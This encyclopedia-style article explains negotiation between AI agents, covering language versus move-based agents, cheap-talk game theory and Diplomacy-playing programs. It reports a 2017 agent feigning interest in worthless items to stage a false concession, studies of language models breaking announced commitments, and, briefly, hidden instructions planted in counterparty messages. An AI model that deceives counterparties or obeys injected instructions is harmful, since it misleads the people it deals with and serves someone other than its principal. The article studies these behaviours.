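# Negotiation in Natural Language Between AI Agents

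## Negotiating in words and negotiating in moves

In negotiation between AI agents, two or more computer programs try to reach an agreement, each pursuing its own goals or those of an owner. Research on automated negotiation goes back decades, and most of it concerned programs that exchange structured offers, such as a price, a quantity or a division of goods. Agents built on large language models (systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text) can also bargain in ordinary language by arguing, explaining, making promises and drawing up terms.

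### One deal, made twice

Two players, A and B, have to divide three books, two hats and a ball. A values each book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and the ball at 1. B values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 2. The whole pile is worth 10 points to either player. Neither can see the other's values, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The example comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Lewis, Yarats and colleagues paid people online to play thousands of such games by text message and then trained software on the conversations.

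In Lewis and colleagues' example conversation for this pile, A asks for the books and the hats and offers B the ball. B answers, "Give me a book too and we have a deal", and A agrees. A gets two books and two hats, worth 8 points, and B gets a book and the ball, worth 4. This division is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would give one of them more without giving the other less. The total would be higher if A took only the hats, which would give A 6 points and B 8.

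The same negotiation can be done without words. Each player may only accept the other's last proposal or give three numbers for the books, hats and balls it wants to keep. A proposes 3, 2, 0. B proposes 1, 0, 1. A accepts, and the deal is the same as before. This pile can be divided in only 24 ways, so the full list of moves is short, and three numbers convey nearly everything the two players needed to tell each other.

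### Two kinds of agent

A fixed set of moves like this one is called an action space. An action-space agent receives the situation as arrays of numbers (tensors), chooses a move from the action space, and has no ordinary language. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) built such agents for a version of the same game with peppers, cherries and strawberries. At each turn, the agent receives the size of the pile, its own values and the other side's last proposal. It outputs a probability of accepting and, for each type of item, a probability for every number from 0 to 5. The agent's policy is the rule that maps these inputs to these probabilities.

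The agent learns that policy from reward alone. It starts by making arbitrary choices and receives its share of the points. Training then makes the choices that led to above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Cao and colleagues repeated this over 500,000 batches of 128 games, about 64 million in all, without showing the agents how a person bargains. In one of their transcripts, one agent opens by asking for four strawberries from a pile that holds one. Three turns later, the demands have come down to a division worth 37 points to one agent and 35 to the other.

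The software of Lewis and colleagues takes in six integers (the count and value of each type of item) and the conversation so far, then generates its reply one word at a time. It was first trained to imitate 5,808 human conversations. After this stage it wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly, because it compromised too readily. A second stage of training rewarded it for the points it scored against a fixed copy of the imitator. The copy had to stay fixed because when both sides kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language.

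That small network knew only this game. Today's language model agents are built on models trained on a huge range of human writing and then trained further to follow instructions, so they can be given their task in plain text. The set-up in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) is typical. Every turn, the model reads the whole conversation, the current offer and a block of instructions, then writes two or three sentences and a structured action for the software to execute. Unlike agents that negotiate only in moves, most language model negotiators therefore use words as well, and the habits behind their moves come largely from text that people wrote.

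### What language adds

The game of books and hats has only 24 possible divisions, and the agents cannot add another by talking. Most real deals have no complete list of possible outcomes. A buyer who cannot meet a price can suggest later delivery, a smaller first order or a share of future sales, even if nobody included those terms when setting up the negotiation. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of older and newer agent systems, contrasts classic agents, which have explicit utility functions and follow fixed protocols, with language model agents, which can work through problems with many issues that are hard to model mathematically, but whose results are less predictable and harder to analyse formally.

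With words, a player can also say things that the other side would have to guess from a bare offer. It can give a reason ("I already own a hat"), state a condition ("if you take the ball, I will give up a book"), or make a claim about a private fact, such as its reservation price, the worst price it would still accept. It can also promise to do something later that is not part of the present offer. Offers alone convey some of this information, since a player who keeps asking for the hats reveals that hats matter to it, but a sequence of offers cannot express "I will help you next time".

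An agent that negotiates in English can also deal with strangers, as long as they read English. Cao and colleagues note that agents that learn only by playing against particular partners tend to fit themselves to those partners. Some of their agents could also send strings of symbols with no prior meaning, and one pair came to use messages such as the number 3 repeated six times. Any meaning these messages had was shared only with one trained partner. The people who bargained in English with the software of Lewis and colleagues believed they were talking to other people, and few seemed to notice otherwise.

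### What language costs

A sentence can leave it unclear whether there is a deal. Some of the trained negotiators in *Deal or No Deal?* opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. This probably happened because messages that began that way in the human conversations usually came at the end and met no further haggling, so training on reward favoured the phrase. Designers now often keep talk separate from commitment. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), an agent has one tool for sending free text and others for making and answering formal offers, so the software can determine what the parties settled without interpreting a sentence.

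Language also lets an agent say things that don't match what it does or wants. In another game from 2017, each hat was worth 5 points to the software, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. It asked for everything except the ball. The person refused, writing that the ball would not give them anything, although it was worth 2 points to them. The software then settled for the hats alone, which looked like a large concession but still gave it the maximum score of 10.

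Finally, a message can influence the agent that reads it, usually through persuasion but sometimes through hidden instructions. Text from another party can contain commands that the reading agent treats as part of its own task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines this weakness in agents that handle material from outside providers. An agent that reads only three numbers between 0 and 5 cannot be given hidden instructions this way.

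### Broken promises and lies

An agent breaks a promise when it acts against a commitment it stated earlier, even if it meant to keep that commitment when it made it. An agent lies when it says something it believes is false or makes a promise it does not intend to keep. An agent that promises a discount in good faith and then changes its mind has therefore broken a promise without lying. A seller that invents a rival bidder is lying, even if it has made no promise.

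The distinction matters because experimenters can identify a broken promise by comparing a message with a move, but to identify a lie they need evidence of what the speaker believed or meant. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier language models in games with fully specified payoffs and found that the models departed from a publicly announced move in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In most of these cases, the model's written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The paper calls the departures lies, but by the definitions above they are broken promises. The missing awareness is a reason to doubt that they are lies, though not a decisive one, since written reasoning may not reveal everything that produced a choice. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a companion study, comes closer to testing intention by examining premeditation in repeated games. It also criticizes the few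 earlier studies of promise-breaking for treating all departures alike, regardless of who gained from them.

An agent that cannot act after a conversation ends may still promise to write tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises like this, which the agent's deployment makes impossible to keep from the start, and connects them to the philosopher John Searle's point that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot perform the act. Calling these promises deception would misdescribe them, but a partner who relied on one may lose as much as if it had been deceptive.

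### Channel, training and binding force

Three features of a negotiation are easy to confuse: the channel (words or moves), the training (reward, human text, or both), and whether a deal binds. A deal binds if the rules, a contract or a third party enforces it. Words usually do not bind and formal offers usually do, but this is a design choice. For example, a contract binds even though it is made of words, while raising an army on a border is a move that commits nobody.

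Whether agents negotiate in words or in moves does not determine how they are trained. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) placed nine language models, trained on human text, in a market with rule-based, optimising and learned negotiators. All of them faced the same restrictions on legal offers, under a protocol made for numbers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses rewards to further train language models that still bargain in words.

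Many comparisons change two of these features at once. In Cao and colleagues' study, agents could communicate through visible proposals, which bound the sender once the other side accepted, or through the meaningless symbols, which bound nobody. Self-interested agents with only the symbols obtained 75% of the best possible joint score, no better than the 77% they reached without communication. With both channels open, they reached 87%. These results don't show that talk is useless between selfish agents, because the symbols differed from the proposals in binding force as well as form and, unlike English words, had no meaning until training supplied one.

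A cleaner test keeps the models and rules the same and removes only the words. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, bargain over the quantity and payment in a supply contract. With messages, the agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, before any deduction for delay. With numerical offers only, they agreed in 96.4% and captured 92.8%. Messages helped a little with these outcomes but had more effect on how the agents split the profit, at least for some models. GPT-5-mini's average share as buyer, against a copy of itself, rose from 41.9% to 51.3% without messages, while five of the nine models showed no detectable shift. The test is also a hard one for language, because agents bargaining over two numbers with known payoff formulas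 have little to discuss.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) made a similar comparison using people and older and smaller OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1-mini. Buyer and seller could both accept any price from $225,000 to $235,000. Without words, every buyer played by a model opened at exactly $225,000, while people still reliably settled near the middle of that range.

| Negotiation | Channel | Source of behaviour | What binds |
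|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, proposals | Numbers | Reward | An accepted proposal |
| Cao and colleagues, symbols | Symbols without prior meaning | Reward | An accepted proposal that the other side cannot see |
| Lewis and colleagues | English | Human conversations, then reward | A division that both sides enter identically |
| Liang and Xu, with messages | English and numbers | Large language models | An accepted contract |
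| Liang and Xu, without messages | Numbers | The same models | An accepted contract |

### Two basic games

When nothing enforces a deal, whether an agent keeps it depends on its payoffs, the numbers that show how good each outcome is for that agent. Suppose two agents have agreed to exchange goods, and each must decide whether to send its part before knowing what the other has done. In each cell below, the row agent's payoff comes first.

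| | Other keeps the deal | Other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the deal** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Break it** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Breaking the deal yields 5 instead of 4 if the other agent keeps it, and 3 instead of 0 if the other agent breaks it. Breaking the deal is better in either case, so it is the dominant choice. Two agents that reason this way get 3 each, when they could have had 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to break the deal alone (here 5), R is the reward when both keep it (4), P is the punishment when both break it (3), and S is the payoff of the "sucker" who alone keeps it (0). Mutual breach is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma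 is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates.

Lowering the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 5 to 3 turns the game into a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
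| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now there are two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. A hunter who is sure what the other will hunt does best to hunt the same, but doubt can keep them from hunting stag together. If p is the probability that the other hunts stag, then hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3 for certain, so hunting stag is better only if p is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the chances are even will hunt hare.

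An agreement to hunt stag is self-enforcing because each side wants to keep it as long as it expects the other to, but an agreement to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma is not. Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged, therefore seems more likely to help players cooperate in the stag hunt.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the research on promises between agents uses Diplomacy, a board game from the 1950s that combines both problems. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, each of which sustains one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 wins. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so a single army cannot dislodge another. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which may belong to another player. For example, a French army in Burgundy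 can take Munich from a German army if an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack. Before each round of movement the players talk, usually in private, and can promise anything. Then everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. The rules do not enforce promises, and France learns whether Italy kept its word only when the orders are revealed. Researchers call this form press Diplomacy. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played it against people in English. In no-press Diplomacy the players exchange no messages, and an agent can show its intentions only through its orders.

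## What game theory says about promises that do not bind

### Babbling

Every cheap-talk game has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which messages change nothing. If the receiver ignores whatever the sender says, the sender loses nothing by repeating one phrase or talking at random. If the sender's words then have no connection with what it knows, the receiver is right to ignore them. Neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

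This can happen even if nobody has a reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that has to give a new employee either a demanding or an undemanding job. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and the company thinks the two are equally likely. The demanding job suits high ability (2 points for her, 1 for the company), the undemanding job suits low ability (1 for her, 3 for the company), and a mismatch gives both nothing. The obvious outcome is that she tells the truth and the company believes her. But in another equilibrium, she babbles and the company gives her the undemanding job whatever she says, because that job is worth 1.5 points to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one.

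Farrell and Rabin consider the babbling outcome absurd for people who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They may disbelieve "my ability is high", but they will understand it. Agents that begin without a language have no such starting point. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, self-interested agents given meaningless symbols did no better than agents that could not communicate, as one would expect from babbling.

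A full language also lets an agent withhold information. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a worker knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals which one, the company hires her for that task, and she gets 2 points and the company 5. If the company hires her as a manager who picks the task, each gets 3. If her only possible messages are "task 1" and "task 2", there is an equilibrium in which she reveals the answer. In English, she can refuse to tell until she has the manager's job, and the company does better by agreeing than by guessing. Agents with a short list of messages may therefore disclose more than agents that can say anything.

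### How much a biased speaker can convey

Most negotiators share some interests and conflict on others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much one message can convey in that situation. Suppose a contractor knows the size of a job, t, while the client knows only that t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The contractor sends a message, and the client then sets a budget, y. The client wants the budget to match the job and loses (y − t)². The contractor wants the budget to exceed t by a fixed amount b, the bias, and loses (y − t − b)². Both know b.

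Exact honesty cannot last, because if the client believed every figure, the contractor would report t + b and get the budget it wanted. If the client subtracted b from every report, the contractor would report t + 2b.

Vague messages can remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the contractor says only whether the job is small or large, with a dividing line at c. The client's best budget is the midpoint of the range it has heard, which is c/2 for a small job and (1 + c)/2 for a large one. A contractor whose job lies exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two messages, so the budget it wants, c + b, must lie halfway between the two budgets, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b. A contractor with a smaller job may want more than the "small" budget, but the "large" budget would exceed what it wants by more than the "small" budget falls short.

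The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. As a 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N messages, the lowest range has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. This length must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The largest N that meets this condition gives the most informative equilibrium.

Take b = 1/20. Three messages are possible, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, but four are not, since 2 × 4 × 3 × 1/20 = 1.2. The lowest range has length 1/3 − 4/20 = 2/15, and each later range is 3/15 longer than the one before. The cut points are therefore 2/15 and 7/15, which match the general formula that *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives.

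| Message | Size of the job | Client's budget |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| "Medium" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| "Large" | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

The messages are least precise about large jobs. Each range must be wider than the one below it, or a contractor whose job is just under a cut point would gain by claiming the larger size. The messages still help the client, whose average loss falls from 1/12 (about 0.083) without any information to about 0.016 with these three messages.

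Once b reaches 1/4, the client can learn nothing from the contractor's messages, even though both sides still agree that bigger jobs need bigger budgets. At that point the dividing line between "small" and "large", 1/2 − 2b, falls to 0, so the contractor would call every job large.

The model does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. At b = 1/20 they could also use two messages, or babble. Both players do best on average with three messages, and Crawford and Sobel favoured the most informative equilibrium partly for that reason. But Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments, doubt that players with conflicting interests have an obvious way to settle on it. The limit applies only when the sender speaks only once. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that a long conversation can achieve more, even if only one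 side has private information. That matters for language model agents, which usually exchange many messages.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which people played this game. As the model predicts, messages carried less information when the players' interests were further apart. Average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium, but senders consistently revealed more than the model predicts.

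### Messages about intentions

A promise concerns something the speaker controls, so the listener also has to ask whether the speaker will still want to do it later. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two colleagues want to have dinner together and do not mind where. If one says "I'm going to the Italian place", the message is both. The speaker has a reason to go there if the listener believes it, and would have no reason to say it if they were going somewhere else.

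Agreement is harder when the two sides want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Farrell (1987) showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that talk can then achieve partial but never complete coordination, however small the conflict. Suppose two firms must each adopt one of two technical standards. If they match, the firm that prefers the shared standard gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they don't match, both get nothing. If they cannot talk and both follow the same rule, each picks its favourite two thirds of the time, and they match in 44% of cases. Suppose instead that both announce a choice at the same moment, stick to it if the announcements match, and otherwise play as before. Each firm will then announce its own favourite four times out of five, matches rise to 62%, and each firm's average payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.93. Farrell and Rabin report Rabin's later result that,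 with enough rounds of talk, each side can expect at least what it would get by accepting the other's favourite, which here is 1.

### Aumann's objection

In the stag hunt described earlier, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other player does, so has no reason to mislead anyone. The game theorist Robert Aumann changed that payoff in 1990.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
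| **Cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Defect** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium and the best outcome for both players, so the promise "I will cooperate" is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a player who means to defect would say it too, since that player gets 8 if the other cooperates and only 7 if the other defects. Aumann concluded that the players cannot infer from an agreement to cooperate what either of them will do. Cooperating is also risky, since it is the better choice only for a player who is more than seven eighths sure that the other will cooperate.

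Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but still suspected that talk would help a good deal. In a 1988 paper, Farrell had replied that it matters whether a player decides before or after speaking. A player who has already decided to defect will promise to cooperate anyway, as Aumann says. But a player who speaks before deciding can expect the listener to believe the promise, which makes keeping it the player's best choice. Both views are consistent because they rest on different beliefs about whether the listener will trust the message.

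*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested the two views with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. One player in each pair could tick a box to say which move they intended to make. In three versions of Aumann's game, both players cooperated in 16% of pairs without a message and in 86% when the sender wrote the message before choosing a move. When the sender chose first and wrote afterwards, the figure was 38%, but behaviour varied widely between groups. After a promise to cooperate, players in one group of six cooperated 3 times out of 46, while those in another cooperated all 60 times.

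These results refute the strong claim that a self-serving message can have no effect, and they support Farrell on the order of decisions. They do not show that talk always produces cooperation in this game. Charness describes an earlier experiment in which both players sent messages, which raised the share of cooperative moves only from 19% to 42%. When Charness repeated it with the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. The number of speakers may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in their participants and in how players sent messages.

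### Promises in the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, breaking the deal is the dominant choice, so even a trusting listener has no reason to cooperate. The promise "I will keep the deal" is not self-committing, because the speaker gains by breaking it even if the listener believes it. It is also not self-signalling, because the speaker wants the listener to keep the deal whether or not the speaker plans to. Talk should therefore have no effect on what either player does.

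The students in Charness's experiment came close to this prediction. To check whether people simply felt bound by a written promise, Charness had some of them play a prisoner's dilemma with the same message forms. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairings but kept their word in 7 of those 71, and receivers rarely trusted them.

Repeating the game changes the incentives. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but after every round there is an 80% chance of another, so the game lasts five rounds on average. A player can reciprocate, which here means keeping the deal until the other side breaks it and then breaking it in every later round. Two reciprocators each get 4 per round, or 20 in total on average. Against a reciprocator, a player who always breaks the deal gets 5 in the first round and 3 in each of the remaining rounds, for an average total of 17. The reciprocator gets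 nothing in the first round and an average of 12 in the rest.

| | Other reciprocates | Other always breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocate** | 20, 20 | 12, 17 |
| **Always break** | 17, 12 | 15, 15 |

A promise to reciprocate is now self-committing. With these payoffs, two reciprocators have no reason to break the deal as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Breaking the deal is best in that round whatever has happened before, so neither player can reward good behaviour in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

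Repetition does not entirely remove Aumann's objection, since a player who plans to break the deal still prefers a trusting partner (a payoff of 17 rather than 15). Farrell and Rabin make the same point about a firm that proposes to a competitor that both cut output to raise prices. The firm would like its competitor to accept even if it did not intend to cut its own output. But trust is less risky in the repeated game than in Aumann's single game, because a player who thinks the other is more likely than not to reciprocate does better by reciprocating.

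Reputation can replace repeated play with the same partner. If later partners can find out who broke a deal, losing their trust is the penalty, in place of the four bad rounds. This works only if records of past behaviour are accurate and visible, and if a player cannot escape them by starting again under a new name. Contracts and sanctions, covered in a later section, work differently because they change the payoffs of the deal itself.

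Experiments with people suggest that talk can greatly increase cooperation when the game repeats. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that talk before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation by 53 percentage points in an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. In Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment, people played against GPT-5.2, and one chat before each game raised the people's cooperation from 49% to 84%. Participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish, although in theory punishment is what makes the promises worth keeping.

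### Bargaining over hidden values

A negotiator who names a price usually knows its own reservation price but not the other side's. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee that a buyer and a seller trade whenever the buyer values the item more. They proved that none can, under these conditions:

- One seller has one indivisible item, and there is one buyer.
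- Each side knows only its own value for the item, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in a known range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about expected gains in money and the item.
- Either side may refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

The proof covers every possible set of rules, including those that allow any amount of conversation. A mediator could reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure by asking each side for its value in confidence and then doing what a side with that value would have done. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. So the proof only needs to show that no mediator can both make honesty worthwhile and arrange every beneficial trade, unless somebody adds money.

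A negotiator's statement about its value also affects the price, so it can gain by misstating that value. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two trade at the midpoint of their stated values whenever the buyer's is higher. The seller's value is 0.4, and the buyer states its own value honestly. If the seller is honest too, its average gain is 0.09. If it claims a value of 0.5, it loses the deals with buyers between 0.4 and 0.5, which were worth little to it, but gets a better price from all the others, and its average gain rises to 0.1125. The buyer has the same reason to understate its value.

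When the seller asks for more than its value and the buyer offers less than its value, they miss some good deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an equilibrium found by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4 and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the ones with the smallest gains. In this example, no procedure that lets both sides walk away has an equilibrium with a higher average total gain.

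The theorem does not imply that negotiators must lie in the sense used here, because a seller can make a formal offer of 0.52 without claiming anything about their value. A seller who says "I can't go below 0.52" does make such a claim, but the incentive to say it is the same as the incentive to make the offer.

The theorem also depends on its conditions. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above some figure and the seller's is below it, trading at that figure is always efficient. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give a case where the ranges overlap but each party has only two possible values. The seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes natural examples in which efficient trade is possible because the parties' preferences don't take the simple form the theorem assumes.

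Talk can still carry some information about a seller's position. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and argued that some sellers use round asking prices to show that they would accept less for a quick sale. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Patient sellers have no reason to copy this signal, because they would rather wait for a better price.

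### People get more out of talk than the theory allows

Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, let people talk before they bargained, with each side's value hidden from the other. The pairs reached more of the mutually beneficial deals than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. Many pairs agreed while talking on a single price that reflected both sides' values, so they no longer needed to make guarded offers. Farrell and Rabin, who discuss an earlier version of this work, conclude that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this by assuming that lying lowers the liar's payoff.

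The medium affects the size of this advantage. *Behind the Screens* (Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues, 2023) found that efficient decisions were 22.5 percentage points less common when people bargained through digital media than when they met in person, and experience did not remove the gap. Results from face-to-face bargaining may therefore be a poor guide to agents that exchange only text.

Reviews of social dilemma experiments also find more cooperation than the theory predicts. David Sally's 1995 review covered several decades of experiments on conversation and cooperation. Farrell and Rabin, who cite a draft of it, note that people often treat a prisoner's dilemma with moderate stakes as though it were a stag hunt, wanting to cooperate if the other person does. For such players a promise can be self-committing, because the payoff table leaves out how they feel about betraying somebody.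 Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2010 review by Daniel Balliet as evidence that communication is among the strongest aids to cooperation in social dilemmas. Balliet found no reliable difference between talk before the game and talk throughout it.

These reviews seem to conflict with Charness's prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which promises were almost worthless. The most likely explanation is that Charness's senders could only tick a box for an anonymous stranger, while many of the other experiments allowed open discussion, in which people can explain themselves, ask for a commitment and give one in return. Language model agents can usually talk this freely, but they may not have anything like the human reluctance to break a promise.

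### Predictions to test

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) argue in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that neither game theory nor evidence from humans settles how language models will respond to messages. A model trained on human text may have picked up human habits of honesty, but an agent trained only on its own reward has had no human text to learn them from. A fair test needs to include the same game without messages, because otherwise an agent that cooperates regardless of what it hears would look like one that keeps agreements. It should also record whether the agent chose its move before or after writing its message.

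| Game | Self-interested players, in theory | People, in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One side has private information | Messages become vaguer as interests diverge, then carry nothing | The same trend, but messages reveal more than predicted |
| Aumann's game | Messages have no effect if Aumann is right | Cooperation rises, most clearly if the message comes before the choice |
| Single prisoner's dilemma | Messages have no effect | Ticked promises do little, while open discussion often helps |
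| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Promises are worth keeping only if another round is likely enough | Talk raises cooperation sharply |
| Bargaining, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | At most 84% of the possible gains | With talk, pairs bargaining over hidden values exceed the theoretical limit |

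## Experiments with agents that bargain without language

Agents that can only choose moves cannot argue or promise, so any cooperation between them depends on their incentives and what they have learned about each other's behaviour. Most of the main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by today's standards. Some agents learned from reward alone, while others first learned from records of human play, and the two kinds often could not work together.

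### Reading the board and choosing orders

In no-press Diplomacy, a unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player can have up to 17 units, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a single turn. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in *No Press Diplomacy* by training an agent called DipNet to imitate human players.

DipNet receives the board as a list of numbers for each of 81 locations (75 provinces and six separate coasts). Some numbers record the type of province, any unit there, and who owns the unit and the supply centre. Others describe the orders from the last round of movement, including whose unit each support order helped and whom it threatened, because those orders show who is friendly with whom. The network then passes information between neighbouring provinces 16 times. Eight times would have worked about as well, perhaps because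 the most distant places on the map are eight steps apart. DipNet then chooses orders one unit at a time, roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right. Each choice takes the earlier ones into account, so an army can support an attack that DipNet has just ordered.

DipNet's training data came from 156,468 human games. Players had exchanged private messages in about two thirds of them, but the data did not include the messages. When given a player's earlier orders in the same turn, DipNet predicted the next order correctly 61% of the time. It won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, the best rule-based program of the time, while one copy of Albert won 5.8% against six copies of DipNet.

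### Signalling through orders

People who play without messages still communicate through their orders. A player can offer an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or propose a draw by trying to send units to Switzerland. Some websites accept impossible orders, which players use as hints. For example, Russia might suggest that France attack England by ordering its army in St Petersburg to support an attack from Paris on London, even though Paris and London are not adjacent.

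These signals are much less effective than words. Paquette and colleagues found that 7.7% of orders supporting another player's unit were decisive in human games without messages, compared with 23.6% in games with private messages. Support was decisive if the attack or defence would have failed without it. Players supported each other about equally often in both kinds of game, so messages seem to have helped them give support where it was needed. But players chose which kind of game to join, so differences between the players may explain part of the gap.

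DipNet's support for other players was decisive 10.2% of the time. Further reward-based training through self-play, in which it played against copies of itself, made its cooperation less effective, and the figure fell to 5.3%.

### Searching for an equilibrium

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) added planning to imitation. On each turn, its agent, SearchBot, uses an imitation network to list likely sets of orders for each of the seven players. It then simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. In each simulation, every player picks a set from its list, and the network plays two or three more rounds and estimates the final scores.

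After each simulation, SearchBot updates a running total, called regret, for every set of orders. It adds the score the set would have earned against the other players' choices and subtracts the score the player could expect from its current mix of sets. In the next simulation, players choose among the sets with positive regret in proportion to their totals, so a set with a regret of 3 is three times as likely to be chosen as a set with a regret of 1. This method, regret matching, is guaranteed to lead to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not in games with seven players.

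SearchBot still played well against people, scoring 26.6% on average in 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, where seven equal players would score 14.3% each. It ranked 17th of 901 players. The two top finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention then played 35 games against six copies of SearchBot to look for weaknesses. They scored 5.7%, compared with 39.1% against six copies of DipNet.

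### Why self-play alone was not enough

SearchBot still learned from human play which orders were sensible. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained without any human games. DORA starts with random networks and plays against itself. On each turn it computes an approximate equilibrium over a short list of candidate orders, then uses the result to improve how it evaluates positions and selects future candidates. It finds new candidates by making small changes to good ones, such as giving new orders to a few neighbouring units.

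In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance. The seven-player results, shown in the table below, were very different. Each score is for one agent playing against six copies of another, and an equal share would be 14.3%.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
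|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. DORA only approximates such a strategy, and an agent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time. But the top human players did not find these weaknesses, even though they could practise against DORA as often as they liked.

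This protection disappears when players need each other's help. Suppose France and Italy each have one army next to Munich, and both want Germany out.

| | Italy supports France | Italy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | France takes Munich | Both attacks fail |
| **France supports Italy** | Nobody attacks | Italy takes Munich |

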